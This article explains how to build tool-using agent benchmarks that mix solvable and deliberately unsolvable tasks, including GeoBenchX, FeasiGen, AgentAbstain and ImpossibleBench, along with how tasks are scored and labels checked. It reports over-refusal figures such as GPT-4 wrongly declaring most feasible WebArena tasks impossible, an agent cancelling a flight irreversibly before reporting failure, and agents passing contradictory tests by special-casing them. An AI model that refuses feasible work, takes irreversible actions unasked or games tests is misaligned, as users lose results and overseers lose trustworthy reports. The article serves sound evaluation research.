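# Benchmarks of solvable and deliberately unsolvable tasks for tool-using agents: how to build them and how many tasks they need

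## What solvable and unsolvable tasks measure

A tool-using agent is a language model that works on a task by calling functions, or tools, and reading what they return. The model only writes text, so a program around it supplies a list of tools, runs each call the model writes and returns the result. The model then writes another call or a final answer. Developers compare agents with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a procedure for marking each attempt. In most benchmarks, every task has a solution. Real users also make requests that no sequence of the available calls can fulfill, and the agent should decline these. A benchmark can test whether it does by including both solvable tasks, which an agent can complete correctly with the tools and data provided, and unsolvable tasks, which it cannot.

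*GeoBenchX* (Krechetova and Kochedykov, 2025) is a benchmark of this kind for map-making and spatial analysis. It has 202 tasks, 104 solvable and 98 unsolvable. Each task is a single sentence that someone drafting a report or a news article might type into a chat window, such as "How many people live within 1 km from a railway in Bangladesh?"

### The GeoBenchX agent and its rules

An agent has to chain several tools to answer that question. It can load layers of railway lines and country borders, keep the lines inside Bangladesh, draw a 1,000-meter buffer around them, find the file with gridded population counts and add up the grid cells inside the buffer. Each step is a tool call, and most steps depend on what an earlier call returned. When a call produces a table, the response lists the table's length, its columns, their data types and the number of cells that contain data, so the model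 can find out midway that a column it needs is empty.

Krechetova and Kochedykov used a simple, ready-made loop from the LangGraph software library so that differences in score would come from the language models and not from the engineering around them. They allowed up to 25 rounds of call and response because some complex tasks needed that many and a higher limit did not raise success. They report 23 geospatial tools plus `reject_task`, but their appendix lists 25 entries including `reject_task`. The tools load and filter tables, join them to map layers, compare locations and draw several types of map. The agent works with stored snapshots of 18 statistical data sets (such as World Bank economic indicators), 21 layers of points, lines and borders, and 11 rasters (grids of values such as population or snow cover).

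`reject_task` only returns a message that the task is unsolvable, but the call records that the agent judged the task to be impossible. Without that record, a grader would have to guess whether an agent that stopped had finished the task or concluded that it was impossible. The agent can call `reject_task` immediately or after some exploration.

The agent's prompt contains rules about when to call `reject_task`. If a request is not geospatial and needs none of the tools, the agent should simply answer. If the request is geospatial but the available data or tools cannot satisfy it, the agent should call `reject_task`. If the data cover only part of the geography in the request, the agent must treat the data as unavailable, so that it does not present a map of half of Africa as a map of Africa. Other rules discourage rejection. The agent may not ask the user questions, and it should infer a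 reasonable value when a detail is missing. For instance, if the user gives no date, it should map the latest period with data for more than 70% of the places.

An agent therefore has to distinguish gaps it should fill from gaps that make the task impossible, and the rules do not always make this easy. For example, the 70% rule and the coverage rule seem to conflict when a year has figures for 80% of African countries, because those figures also cover only part of the continent.

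### Solvable with which tools and data

Whether a task is solvable depends on both the request and what the agent has to work with. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (Cheng, Cai and colleagues, 2026) represents a task as a query plus a fixed pool of tools. In its example, a payment request becomes impossible without the payment interface, even if related tools remain. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds the state of the environment, meaning the files, records and accounts that the tools read and change. Changing the query, the environment or the tools can turn a task that the agent should do into one that it should decline. The Bangladesh example would become unsolvable, with the same wording, if the railway layer stopped at the Indian side of the border.

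The designer of such a benchmark must therefore fix the set of tools, because an agent with a web browser might find the missing railway lines and make the label "unsolvable" wrong. The data must also stay fixed. Krechetova and Kochedykov stored snapshots to avoid failed connections and unannounced changes in online sources. Snapshots also protect the labels, because if a live source added a Bangladesh layer, it would be wrong to keep rejecting the tasks that needed it. The rules must also define what counts as completing a task. Without the coverage rule, an agent that mapped the available two-thirds of a region, and said so, could reasonably claim to have done the task.

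Vague requests are harder to classify as solvable or unsolvable. In one GeoBenchX task, the user asks for a comparison of freshwater use in African countries with and without "significant" railway networks. Krechetova and Kochedykov accept a rejection here because the user has not said what counts as significant, but they also accept separate maps, a combined map, or statistics based on a threshold that the agent picks. Liu and colleagues use a broader category of tasks to decline, which includes some that an agent could carry out but should not, for example because two records contradict each other. They accept a request for clarification as well as a refusal. Rejection rates from the two benchmarks are therefore not directly comparable.

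### The four outcomes

The agent either attempts a task or rejects it, and the task is either solvable or not. Four outcomes cover every run:

| | The agent attempts the task | The agent rejects the task |
|---|---|---|
| **Solvable task** | Solved if the result is correct, otherwise a failed attempt | False rejection |
| **Unsolvable task** | Failed attempt, whatever the result looks like | Correct rejection |

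An attempt at an unsolvable task fails by definition, but it may not look like a failure. Krechetova and Kochedykov found that some agents mapped only the part of the geography that the data covered, and some changed the task into one they could solve. The user then receives a finished map that answers a different question. Failed attempts also cost money. In Cheng and colleagues' payment example, stopping early cost less than a tenth as much as continuing until the attempt failed.

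The damage can be worse when tools change things in the world. Liu and colleagues describe agents that cancel a traveler's flight, discover that no suitable replacement exists and only then report that the rebooking failed. They count such a run as a failure despite the honest report, because the agent rejected the task only after the irreversible cancellation. A false rejection does less visible harm, since the user goes without a result that the agent could have produced and may never learn that it was possible.

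When a benchmark contains only solvable tasks, an agent does better to try than to reject a task, however much it doubts it can finish, because trying might succeed and rejecting gains nothing. Cheng and colleagues argue that existing agent benchmarks mostly have this form and mostly reward persistence. If all the tasks are unsolvable, a program can instead get full marks by rejecting every request without reading it.

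By Liu and colleagues' measure, an agent that always acts scores 100% on the tasks it should do and 0% on those it should decline, and an agent that always refuses scores the reverse. They therefore pair each solvable task with an unsolvable one that differs by a single controlled change, and give credit only when the agent gets both right. An agent that always acts or always refuses then scores zero, and one that decides at random, regardless of the task's content, has an expected score of at most 25%.

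The same problem occurs in product development. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a 2026 guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warns that "one-sided evals create one-sided optimization." If a team tests only whether an agent searches the web when it should, it may end up with an agent that searches for almost everything. Anthropic's own web search tests therefore included questions that Claude should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple.

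Including both solvable and unsolvable tasks helps little if a benchmark reports only a combined score. *WebArena* (2023), a benchmark of 812 tasks on realistic copies of websites, includes some that are impossible on those sites, such as finding a shop's phone number when the shop does not list one. The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4 with and without an instruction to stop if it believed a task was impossible. With the instruction, GPT-4 recognized 77.78% of the impossible tasks, but it completed only 8.63% of the feasible ones and wrongly declared 54.9% of them impossible. Without the instruction, it recognized 44.44% of the impossible tasks and completed 13.02% of the feasible ones.

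The version without the instruction had the higher total score, 14.41% against 11.70%. That ranking depends heavily on the mix of tasks, because the published percentages are consistent with only 36 of the 812 tasks being impossible. If half the tasks were impossible, the same success rates on each type of task would give total scores of about 43% with the instruction and 29% without it.

An even split between solvable and unsolvable tasks lets a program score about 50% by rejecting everything. On GeoBenchX, a program that called `reject_task` on every request would be right on all 98 unsolvable tasks, which make up 49% of the set. Krechetova and Kochedykov first tested seven language models from 2024 and early 2025. When their published rates are pooled, only OpenAI's GPT-4o, at about 51%, scores higher than this program.

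Krechetova and Kochedykov report the two kinds of task separately, which is sensible because they rank the models in roughly opposite orders. OpenAI's o3-mini gave an acceptable answer on 76% of the unsolvable tasks and 21% of the solvable ones, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 14% and 50%. A reader who saw only one set of scores would choose a different model depending on which set it was.

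### Where the idea came from

Tests that include impossible items began in reading comprehension. In the original SQuAD benchmark, a system answers questions about a paragraph by marking a span of its text. Every question had an answer, so systems could do well by picking the span that seemed most related to the question. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, therefore released SQuAD 2.0, which added 53,775 questions that the paragraphs do not answer. Crowdworkers kept these questions on the paragraph's topic and made sure the text held a plausible wrong answer, so that systems could not spot them from word overlap alone. A model design that had scored 85.8 out of 100 on the old version scored 66.3 on the new one, while people scored 89.5. A program that always abstained scored 48.9, the percentage of unanswerable questions in the test set. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues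 (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, applied the idea of closely matched items to language tests in general. They argued that ordinary test sets have systematic gaps that let simple rules score well, and advised researchers to make small edits to existing items that change the correct answer. A model passes the resulting contrast set only if it gets every item right. *WebArena* followed SQuAD 2.0 in including impossible tasks. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ToolBeHonest*, made missing tools the main subject, with 700 samples in which a model must judge, among other things, whether the available tools suffice. The best model scored 45.3 out of 100, and the main source of error was misjudging whether tasks were solvable.

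### A score as an estimate

Claude Sonnet 3.5, the best of the seven models on GeoBenchX's 104 solvable tasks, matched an accepted solution on 53% of them. This figure is exact for those tasks but only an estimate of how often the model would succeed on similar requests, which is what people deploying a mapping assistant want to know.

In its *New Report*, which summarizes a technical publication of February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the choice of questions is partly a matter of luck. Two models can therefore differ clearly on the benchmark without enough evidence to tell whether they differ across the wider universe.

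Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, states the underlying assumption that the questions are a random draw from an infinite, unseen population of possible questions. The observed score then estimates the model's average score over that population, much as a poll estimates the opinion of an electorate.

The number of tasks matters because chance affects scores more on a small benchmark. An agent that would succeed on exactly half of all possible tasks of some type will get at least 70% right about one time in six on a benchmark of 10 such tasks drawn at random, but only about once in 25,000 attempts on a benchmark of 100. Krechetova and Kochedykov chose a little over 200 tasks for this reason, aiming for a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. But because the rankings reverse between solvable and unsolvable tasks, the success rates on the two kinds need to be considered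 separately, and each is based on only about half of the tasks.

Results also depend on luck because an agent may succeed on a task in one run and fail in the next. Miller separates this variation from the variation between questions. Repeated runs reduce the first, but compensating for an unlucky choice of questions requires more questions. Krechetova and Kochedykov set the temperature, which controls randomness in the model's output, to zero wherever the model allowed it, and did not measure how much results varied between runs.

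Treating the tasks as a random sample is convenient but inaccurate. Krechetova and Kochedykov collected seed tasks from professionals and publications, had a language model generate more, and selected the good ones by hand. Their scores therefore represent the population of tasks this process would produce, and adding more tasks from the same process would not bring that population closer to what users really ask. The designers also chose the near-even split between solvable and unsolvable tasks, so it does not show how often people ask a mapping assistant to do something impossible.

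## How to make an unsolvable task that closely resembles a solvable one

A useful unsolvable task looks like something the agent should do. If a designer asks a mapping agent to book a flight, the agent could refuse because of the subject alone, and the designer would not learn whether it notices when the railway layer needed for an ordinary mapping task is missing.

To make an unsolvable task resemble a solvable one, designers mainly write requests that look solvable, remove tools that a solvable task needs, or change only one part of a solvable task. The choice of method affects how easily an agent can pick out the unsolvable tasks without understanding them.

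### Surface clues

Suppose most of the unsolvable tasks in a mapping benchmark asked for contour lines. An agent that rejected every request containing the word "contour" would score well on them without checking its data or tools. The word would be a surface clue, a feature of the request that correlates with the label but is not the reason for it.

Such clues can be strong. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) examines SelfAware, a dataset whose answerable and unanswerable questions came from different sources and cover different kinds of subject. A simple classifier that saw only the words in each question, not their order, separated the two kinds with an AUROC of 0.87. Given a random question of each kind, it would tell which was which 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A language model could therefore do well on SelfAware by recognizing philosophical questions. To control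 for this, the paper also uses a set in which the same question templates ask about either real or invented countries. *Explainable Semantic Text Relations* (2025) describes a similar problem in reading comprehension, where simple rules applied to the question alone can predict whether some crowdsourced questions have an answer in the text.

A benchmark designer can run the same kind of check before testing any agent. The designer trains a classifier on the wording of four-fifths of the requests, scores the remaining fifth, and rotates until every request has a score from a classifier that did not train on it. An AUROC near 0.5 means the classifier can barely distinguish solvable from unsolvable requests by their wording. If the benchmark contains matched pairs, both members of a pair must go into the same fifth. Otherwise the classifier will often have trained on a nearly identical request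 with the opposite label, which pushes the AUROC below chance and can hide a real clue in the wording.

The check is noisy on a small benchmark. With GeoBenchX's 104 solvable and 98 unsolvable tasks, a classifier that guesses at random would score between roughly 0.42 and 0.58 in 95% of cases. A score near 0.5 rules out only the clues that this classifier can use, and a stronger model might find others in the phrasing.

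A high score is possible even when the tasks are well written. If every task comes with the same tools and data, each request is either always solvable or always unsolvable, so some words will rightly predict the label. For example, none of GeoBenchX's tools finds routes through a road network, so a request for driving times is unsolvable however it is phrased. An agent that rejects the request may have checked the tool list, or it may reject anything that mentions driving. To tell which, the designer has to change the tools or data so that the same request is solvable in one version of the task and unsolvable in another.

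### Writing lookalike requests

Krechetova and Kochedykov kept the tools and data of GeoBenchX fixed and varied the requests. To make the unsolvable tasks, they had a language model turn seed tasks into variants that looked solvable but needed data or tools the agent did not have, and then chose among the variants by hand.

A writer who knows the catalog well can make a solvable task unsolvable with small changes. For example, a solvable task might ask how many people in Bangladesh live within a kilometer of a railway. The writer could replace Bangladesh with a country whose railways are missing from the data, or keep Bangladesh and ask how many people live within an hour's drive of a station. An analyst might ask either question. Because partial coverage counts as missing data, the writer can also ask about a whole continent when the data cover only half of it.

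This produces two groups of tasks that are similar overall, but no unsolvable task is paired with a particular solvable one. Suppose an agent rejects 60% of the unsolvable tasks and 20% of the solvable ones. The missing data could explain the gap, but so could differences in topic, wording or number of steps. The designer also cannot check whether the agent would have attempted a specific task it rejected if the data had been there.

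*Load-Bearing Context* (2026) identifies the same weakness in SQuAD 2.0 and SelfAware, whose unanswerable questions have no answerable counterparts. Its test uses linguistic puzzles, which a model solves by working out a pattern from examples. Each unsolvable puzzle is a solvable puzzle with one example deleted.

### Removing the tools that every solution uses

Cheng and colleagues' pipeline, FeasiGen, leaves the request alone and takes away tools. Removing tools at random would not be enough, because an agent can often reach the same result another way. Cheng and colleagues therefore look for the tools that successful agents have in common. For a request q with a fixed pool of tools T, the procedure has five steps:

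1. Several agents attempt the task with the full pool T.
2. The designer keeps the successful runs and records each one's trace, the ordered list of tools it called.
3. Each trace becomes a set, S₁, S₂ and so on, which ignores order and repetition.
4. The intersection of these sets, C = S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ … ∩ Sₖ, contains the tools that appear in every successful run. These are the "critical tools".
5. The designer deletes them from the pool. The unsolvable task is the same request q with the smaller pool T′ = T ∖ C.

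In a toy example, three agents answer the Bangladesh question with a pool of seven tools: `load`, `filter`, `select`, `buffer`, `sum_raster`, `plot` and `centroid`.

| Agent | Successful trace | Set of tools |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | load, load, filter, buffer, sum_raster | {load, filter, buffer, sum_raster} |
| 2 | load, load, select, buffer, sum_raster, plot | {load, select, buffer, sum_raster, plot} |
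| 3 | load, filter, load, select, buffer, sum_raster | {load, filter, select, buffer, sum_raster} |

Agent 2 solved the task without `filter`, and agent 1 solved it without `select`, so neither tool is critical. The intersection of the tools they used is {`load`, `buffer`, `sum_raster`}, and removing it leaves the reduced pool {`filter`, `select`, `plot`, `centroid`}.

An agent with that pool cannot even open a file, so the task is rather obviously unsolvable. If the designer deleted only `buffer`, the agent could load the railways and find the right country before it got stuck. FeasiGen deletes the whole intersection, so it can make tasks more obviously unsolvable than they need to be. In a sample of 283 of its tasks, though, 187 lost just one tool.

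The intersection can also contain tools that are popular but unnecessary. If 80% of successful runs use such a tool, three independent runs will all use it about half the time, and ten will all use it about 11% of the time. Runs by similar models are probably not independent, so unnecessary tools are likely to remain in the intersection more often than this. Deleting them still leaves the task unsolvable if another deleted tool is essential, but if none is essential, the task stays solvable. Using more agents would reduce this risk but leave more tasks with an empty intersection and therefore nothing to delete.

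Cheng and colleagues collected traces with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Human reviewers confirmed that about 95% of the sampled tasks were unsolvable. When they could identify the mistake in the others, it was usually that the pipeline had left an equivalent tool in place. For example, it deleted a dictionary but left a wiki and a search engine. Sometimes the user's message already contained the information the deleted tool would have looked up. FeasiGen cannot detect either problem because it compares only the names of tools.

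The pipeline turned 2,327 original tasks from four existing collections into 1,036 unsolvable ones, a yield of 45%:

| Collection | Original tasks | Unsolvable tasks | Yield | GPT-5.5's success rate on the originals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL (function calls) | 1,453 | 445 | 31% | 83% |
| StableToolBench (tasks with several tools) | 500 | 300 | 60% | 56% |
| API-Bank (varied services) | 209 | 184 | 88% | 46% |
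| τ-bench (airline and retail customer service) | 165 | 107 | 65% | 19% |

Much of the loss comes from Cheng and colleagues' filter, which kept a task only if all the models solved it and shared the same critical tools. This favors easy tasks. It also favors tasks with one obvious route, because when a task has several good routes, they tend to have no tool in common. A missing tool is probably easier to notice when there was only one way to do the job, so rejection rates may be higher than they would be on harder or more open-ended tasks.

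The yields do not quite fit this description of the filter. If the filter kept only tasks that GPT-5.5 had solved, the yield could not exceed GPT-5.5's success rate, but it does in three of the four collections. The construction runs must have differed from the later test runs, perhaps in the number of attempts or the standard of success. The test prompt also included an instruction to stop if a required tool was missing, which may have led models to stop on some solvable tasks.

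Selection also creates a surface clue. If a benchmark mixes the 1,036 unsolvable tasks with all 2,327 originals, 23% of the BFCL requests are unsolvable, compared with 47% of the API-Bank requests. An agent could improve its score by recognizing which collection a request comes from. A designer can avoid this by using only the originals that have an unsolvable counterpart, so that every request appears once as solvable and once as unsolvable. The success rate and the rejection rate then also cover the same requests.

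#### When the model does not need the tool

A task may still be solvable after a tool is deleted, because the model may be able to do the tool's job itself. *Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models* (Treviño, Contant and colleagues, 2025) shows how large this problem can be. Its benchmark, FAIL-TaLMs, starts from 575 solvable tasks, which GPT-4o wrote for combinations of 906 working tools and people then reviewed. The researchers removed necessary tools by hand and sorted the results by whether an ordinary person could easily do the tool's job, such as telling a random joke, or could not, such as simulating a rocket launch.

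GPT-4o still passed 44% of the tasks when the missing tool was easy to replace, but only 11% when it was not. With no tools at all, it passed 29% of the original requests. Removing a joke generator, for example, doesn't make a task unsolvable, because a language model can write a joke without one.

Cheng and colleagues suspect a similar problem in their own data, where models may have memorized answers from public collections. They report how many unsolvable tasks each model "correctly completed", but for every model and collection this equals the number of tasks on which the model failed to stop. Those runs are unlikely to have all ended in correct answers, so the counts probably include wrong ones. Their manual check of 100 such cases is more informative. In 91 of them, the model had given a final answer without calling any of the required tools.

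One remedy is to choose tasks whose answers exist only in the benchmark's data, such as the contents of a fictional customer's account. Another is to forbid workarounds. Cheng and colleagues instruct models not to replace a missing tool with internal knowledge, so an answer from memory counts as a failure even if it is right. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) goes further by deleting critical tools and then rewriting the request to explicitly require them. This rules out substitutes, but few users would name a function in a request, and an agent could detect the missing tool just by checking its name against the tool list.

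### Changing one part of a task

Liu and colleagues make tool removal one case of a more general method, in which the single change to a task can fall on its instruction, its environment or its tools. Their benchmark, AgentAbstain, has 263 matched pairs in eight scenarios:

| Scenario | What changes | Example of a task to decline | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing parameter | Instruction | Send "the patient's record" without saying which patient | 39 |
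| Ambiguous action | Instruction | "Clean up my Gmail", which could mean archive, delete or unsubscribe | 30 |
| Conflicting constraints | Instruction | Find a nonstop flight with at least one stop | 32 |
| High-stakes action | Instruction | Post the user's salary details to a company chat channel | 31 |
| Insufficient tools | Tool list | Send a Slack message using only email tools | 34 |
| Tool failure | Tool behavior | Use an essential tool that returns an error on every call | 34 |
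| Conflicting evidence | Environment | Act on a 2 pm meeting that the calendar lists at 3 pm | 30 |
| Emergent risk | Environment | Clear a temporary folder whose files carry a "do not delete" tag | 33 |

In the first five scenarios, which make up 166 pairs, an agent can see the reason to decline from the instruction and the tool list. In the other 97 pairs, the reason appears only in what a tool returns. Both versions of the task look identical until then, so an agent that rejects one before calling any tool cannot be reacting to the problem the designers planted.

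Only some of these scenarios produce strictly unsolvable tasks. The clearest cases are insufficient tools, tool failure and conflicting constraints, which together have 100 pairs. Whether a missing parameter makes a task unsolvable depends on the benchmark's rules. In GeoBenchX, the agent is told to infer reasonable values, so it should often supply the missing parameter itself.

#### A worked pair

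In one AgentAbstain pair, the user asks the agent to save a boarding pass from an email to a folder. In the solvable version, the user identifies the email as the one "for booking STN-48291 in my Gmail". The unsolvable version, which the agent should decline, omits the booking code but keeps the same inbox, tools and folder. The inbox contains several plausible emails, so saving the boarding pass from any one of them would be a guess. An agent that saves a boarding pass in both versions has guessed despite the missing code. An agent that declines both may be too cautious or unable to do the task.

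But the shortened instruction asks for the email "for booking in my Gmail", which reads as if something is missing. Someone who had forgotten the code would more likely write "for my booking". The deletion leaves a surface clue, and an agent could learn to reject sentences with gaps.

Even when designers change only the instruction, they may need to make more than one edit. In the flight example, the original user asks the agent to "tell me whether there is" a nonstop flight. If the designers had changed only the number of stops, the agent could still have correctly answered "no", so they also changed the request to "find and return" a matching flight. If an agent behaves differently on the two versions, either edit could be the cause.

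Changes to the tools or the environment avoid these problems. In 131 of the 263 pairs, the instruction is the same in both versions, so a text-only classifier cannot do better than chance on them. Across all the pairs, instructions average 308 characters in the version to carry out and 310 in the version to decline. Length is therefore of little help in telling the versions apart, but wording could still help in the 132 pairs where the instruction changed.

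Other benchmarks also build pairs by editing the environment. In *AppWorld-UL* (2026), one task is to return a shirt from the user's past orders. Removing the red shirt from the order history makes the task infeasible, while adding shirts in several colors makes it ambiguous. In *HERA* (2026), both versions must have the same user goal, and a specified change to the environment must explain why only one is feasible. The instructions must not reveal which version the agent has received.

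#### Generating the pairs automatically

Writing pairs like these by hand is slow, because each needs a working environment as well as a request. Liu and colleagues automated it with a pipeline called AbstainGen, in which GPT-5.4 proposes material and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checks it. The two models come from different companies, so the checker is less likely to miss the same problems as the generator.

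The pipeline begins with 800 instructions from eight existing agent benchmarks, 100 for each scenario. GPT-5.4 rewrites each instruction and lists the capabilities the task requires, such as searching email or deleting files. The pipeline then groups these capabilities into environments. A coding agent writes the software for each environment and debugs it until it passes automated tests. This produced 42 environments with 541 tools, without human curation.

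GPT-5.4 then writes the version the agent should carry out, with a plan of the necessary tool calls and their dependencies. Next, it makes the change the scenario calls for and records why the agent should now decline. Each scenario lists changes to avoid because they only seem to make the task unsolvable. For example, a broken `forward_email` tool does not count as a tool failure if the agent can read the message and send it again with `send_email`, and a user who overrides a default setting has not created a conflict.

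Finally, the pipeline runs the plan in the actual environment and discards the pair if any step fails. A successful run is good evidence that the solvable version is feasible. Showing that the other version is unsolvable is harder, because no number of failed runs can prove it. AbstainGen instead uses Claude to look for a way around the supposed obstacle.

### Missing information and contradictory tests

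FAIL-TaLMs also has 599 tasks with missing information. Treviño and colleagues made them by hand, deleting details that a tool needs as input. For example, "What is the weather in Pittsburgh?" becomes "What is the weather?", which still sounds natural. These tasks outnumber the original ones because some requests have several details to delete.

Many of the requests with a missing detail turned out to be solvable. On 33% of them, GPT-4o responded that the information was sufficient and then gave an answer that passed. The grader was also GPT-4o and may have been too lenient with guesses. Even so, removing a detail is a weak way to make a task unsolvable if a sensible assumption can replace it.

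Designers can make the obstacle more exact in programming tasks. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) takes coding tasks from two benchmarks, LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench, and alters the tests that check the agent's code so that they contradict the written specification. In one task, the agent writes a function that counts certain integers. The correct count for one input is 2, but the altered test requires 3.

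ImpossibleBench alters the tests of coding tasks in two ways. The first changes the expected result of a single test, so an agent can pass only by violating the specification, for instance by adding a special case for that input. The second keeps the original test and adds a copy that expects a different result, so no function that always returns the same output for the same input can pass both. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the alterations. For SWE-bench, the researchers then ran the tests on the known correct code and on the unchanged code, and dropped any task where either passed. This removed 8.8% of the tasks with a changed test and 3.4% of those with a contradictory copy. They could not do the same for LiveCodeBench, which has no standard solutions.

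The agent's instructions give the specification priority over the tests, so passing the altered tests is evidence of cheating. This makes scoring easy, but the cheating rate doesn't measure how well an agent recognizes unsolvable tasks, because an agent can notice the contradiction and cheat anyway. When Zhong and colleagues let agents flag a task for human attention and stop, GPT-5's cheating rate on the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory copies fell from 54% to 9%. A benchmark without this option can make an agent seem worse at recognizing unsolvable tasks than it is.

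### Choosing a method

Lookalike requests take the least technical work because one set of tools and data serves the whole benchmark, but people who know the data must review every task. FeasiGen needs no new requests, but it needs a collection of solvable tasks with a reliable test of success. Running three models once on each of 2,327 tasks also takes almost 7,000 runs. AbstainGen takes the most work to set up, but it can then produce new pairs on demand, which helps if the published ones end up in a model's training data.

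GeoBenchX probably has the most realistic requests, because they are based on practitioners' own tasks. FeasiGen's requests are as realistic as the collections they come from. Tools do disappear in practice when a company withdraws a service, but a system less often loses every tool that a task needs while the rest keep working. AgentAbstain's environments are small, with 3 to 29 tools each, and nothing in them changes unless the agent changes it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that results may not fully apply to larger systems where other people are working at the same time.

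Pairs make an agent's behavior easier to explain. If an agent treats the two versions differently, the topic and the difficulty of the original task cannot be the reason, because both versions share them. The difference could still be due to chance. Liu and colleagues ran each task once, and when they repeated the runs for two models, some individual results flipped. A difference on one pair is therefore weak evidence, but a consistent pattern over many pairs is good evidence that the agent responds to the change between versions.

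A designer could combine the strengths of these methods by making an unsolvable copy of each solvable request from practitioners. For the Bangladesh question, the copy could use a railway layer with the Bangladeshi lines removed. Both versions would have the same natural wording, and the agent would have to open the data to discover the problem. GeoBenchX already uses stored snapshots, so this would mostly mean editing copies of files. The designer would have to check that no other layer contains the same railways, and the benchmark would have to load the right version of the data for every run.

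## How to check that each task is labelled correctly

A designer can prove that a task is solvable by finding one sequence of tool calls that works, but proving that it is unsolvable requires ruling out every sequence the agent could try. GeoBenchX's 23 tools and 25 calls allow more than 10³⁴ sequences of tool names, before counting the inputs each tool can take.

The same asymmetry appears in automated planning, where a program looks for actions that lead from a starting state to a goal. Wang and Abdulaziz (2025), in *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems*, explain that a plan is itself a certificate that the problem is solvable, because anyone can check it by carrying out the steps. For most kinds of planning problem, a certificate that no plan exists can be exponentially long. Many problems have shorter certificates, but these require a formal description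 of the goal and of everything each action does. A chat request has no such description, so benchmark designers have to use what the tools and data can provide to argue that a task is unsolvable.

### Why the tool set must be closed

In the unsolvable copy of the Bangladesh question, the railway layer no longer includes the lines in Bangladesh. Any correct answer depends on where those lines are. GeoBenchX has 50 data sets, so a reviewer can check all of them and confirm that none gives the locations. The tools only transform the data they load, so no sequence of calls can recover the missing locations.

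Missing operations are harder to check, because an agent can combine other tools in unexpected ways. For example, GeoBenchX has no tool that measures the distance between two points, but an agent could still find the seaport nearest to a city by drawing larger and larger buffers around the city until one contains a port.

Both arguments require a closed tool set, meaning a fixed list of tools and data. Web access would undermine the first. An agent with a code interpreter could write the missing operation itself, although labels based on missing data would still be correct if the interpreter were offline. Cheng and colleagues restrict FeasiGen to fixed tool pools for this reason.

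A solvable task can also become unsolvable without anyone editing it, if the online services it depends on stop working. In *StableToolBench*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024) retested the services behind ToolBench, an earlier benchmark, and only 44.4% of the calls succeeded.

### Checking solvable tasks

The basic check is to run the reference solution (an accepted answer written as a sequence of tool calls) in the environment the agent will use. AbstainGen does this for every pair. Krechetova and Kochedykov had GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 3.5 draft GeoBenchX's reference solutions, then reviewed and rewrote each one by hand. They do not describe running the rewritten solutions, a step that would catch mistakes such as a misspelled column name.

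Even when the reference solution's calls run, the request may not contain enough information for an agent to work out which calls to make. Suppose the reference solution refunds order 4471, but the user asks for a refund on "my order" and has three orders. The refund call runs, but no agent could know which order to refund.

*A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that checks for this problem. The method, TASTE, starts with a sequence of tools and has a language model write a request and database records to fit it. After the correct calls have run successfully, a verifier agent attempts the task in conversation with a simulated user. The verifier receives the correct calls as hints, but in shuffled order and with some inputs hidden, as in `send_certificate(user_id=????, amount=???)`, so it must work out the order and obtain the missing values. The hints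 make a valid task less likely to fail the check just because it is difficult.

To test the verifier, Keren and colleagues used customer service tasks from τ²-Bench, which already had a corrected version. They counted a task as invalid if the correction had changed an action or substantially rewritten the instruction. The verifier accepted none of the 8 invalid airline tasks and, judging by the published precision, about 2 of the 9 invalid retail tasks. It rejected 25% of the valid airline tasks and 17% of the valid retail tasks. Strict filtering leaves few wrong labels, but losing valid tasks costs money and skews the benchmark toward tasks the verifier can solve. Because the test had only 17 invalid tasks, the rate at which the verifier accepts them is still uncertain.

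Tasks that every agent fails are worth checking by hand, because the task itself may be faulty. Keren and colleagues inspected all 15 such tasks in their finished benchmark and found them all valid.

ToolBench instead had GPT-3.5 judge whether each task was solvable during scoring, and a task it judged unsolvable counted as a pass whatever the agent had done. Guo and colleagues scored two ways of running the same agent on the same 200 tasks, three times each. GPT-3.5 classified 151 to 168 tasks as solvable for the first method and 116 to 132 for the second. It judged about the same number of answers correct for both methods, but the pass rate was 32–38% for the first and 47–55% for the second.

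Guo and colleagues set the labels in advance by having GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro and Claude 2 vote on whether each task was solvable, and kept the 765 of ToolBench's 1,100 tasks that passed. This made the scores more stable, but a vote can be consistently wrong, and a working solution is much better evidence that a task is solvable.

### Checking unsolvable tasks

One valid solution disproves an "unsolvable" label, so a good check searches hard for one. AbstainGen uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a critic to do this, and also applies rules to particular scenarios. For example, when a task depends on a broken tool, that tool must lie on every path to the goal in GPT-5.4's plan. This rule cannot catch a path missing from the plan, so the critic has to find it.

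A designer could also ask strong agents to attempt each unsolvable task without the option to reject it, and have a person inspect any apparent success. If an agent had a 30% chance of finding a hidden solution on each attempt, ten independent attempts would all miss it only about 3% of the time. But a solution that none of the agents would think of could remain hidden after any number of attempts.

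Human reviewers can provide another check. For AgentAbstain, Liu and colleagues had three annotators rate 100 of the 263 pairs. Annotators approved a pair as well designed if an agent could complete the first version, the second contained a genuine reason to decline, and the system prompt favored neither completing the task nor declining it. They approved 96%, 94% and 98% of the pairs, but all three were AgentAbstain authors who had already spent several rounds refining the benchmark. Three non-authors then rated 40 other pairs and approved 92.5%, 95% and 92.5%, which is more independent evidence that most pairs are well designed.

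#### FeasiGen's human check

Cheng and colleagues checked the narrower claim that deleting the critical tools had made a task impossible. They used a standard sample-size formula to choose how many of their 1,036 unsolvable tasks to check, then sampled 283 from the four source collections in proportion to each collection's size. Two annotators with experience of building and testing agents independently judged each task. They looked at the request, the deleted tools and the remaining tools, and decided whether any remaining tool could do the deleted tools' job.

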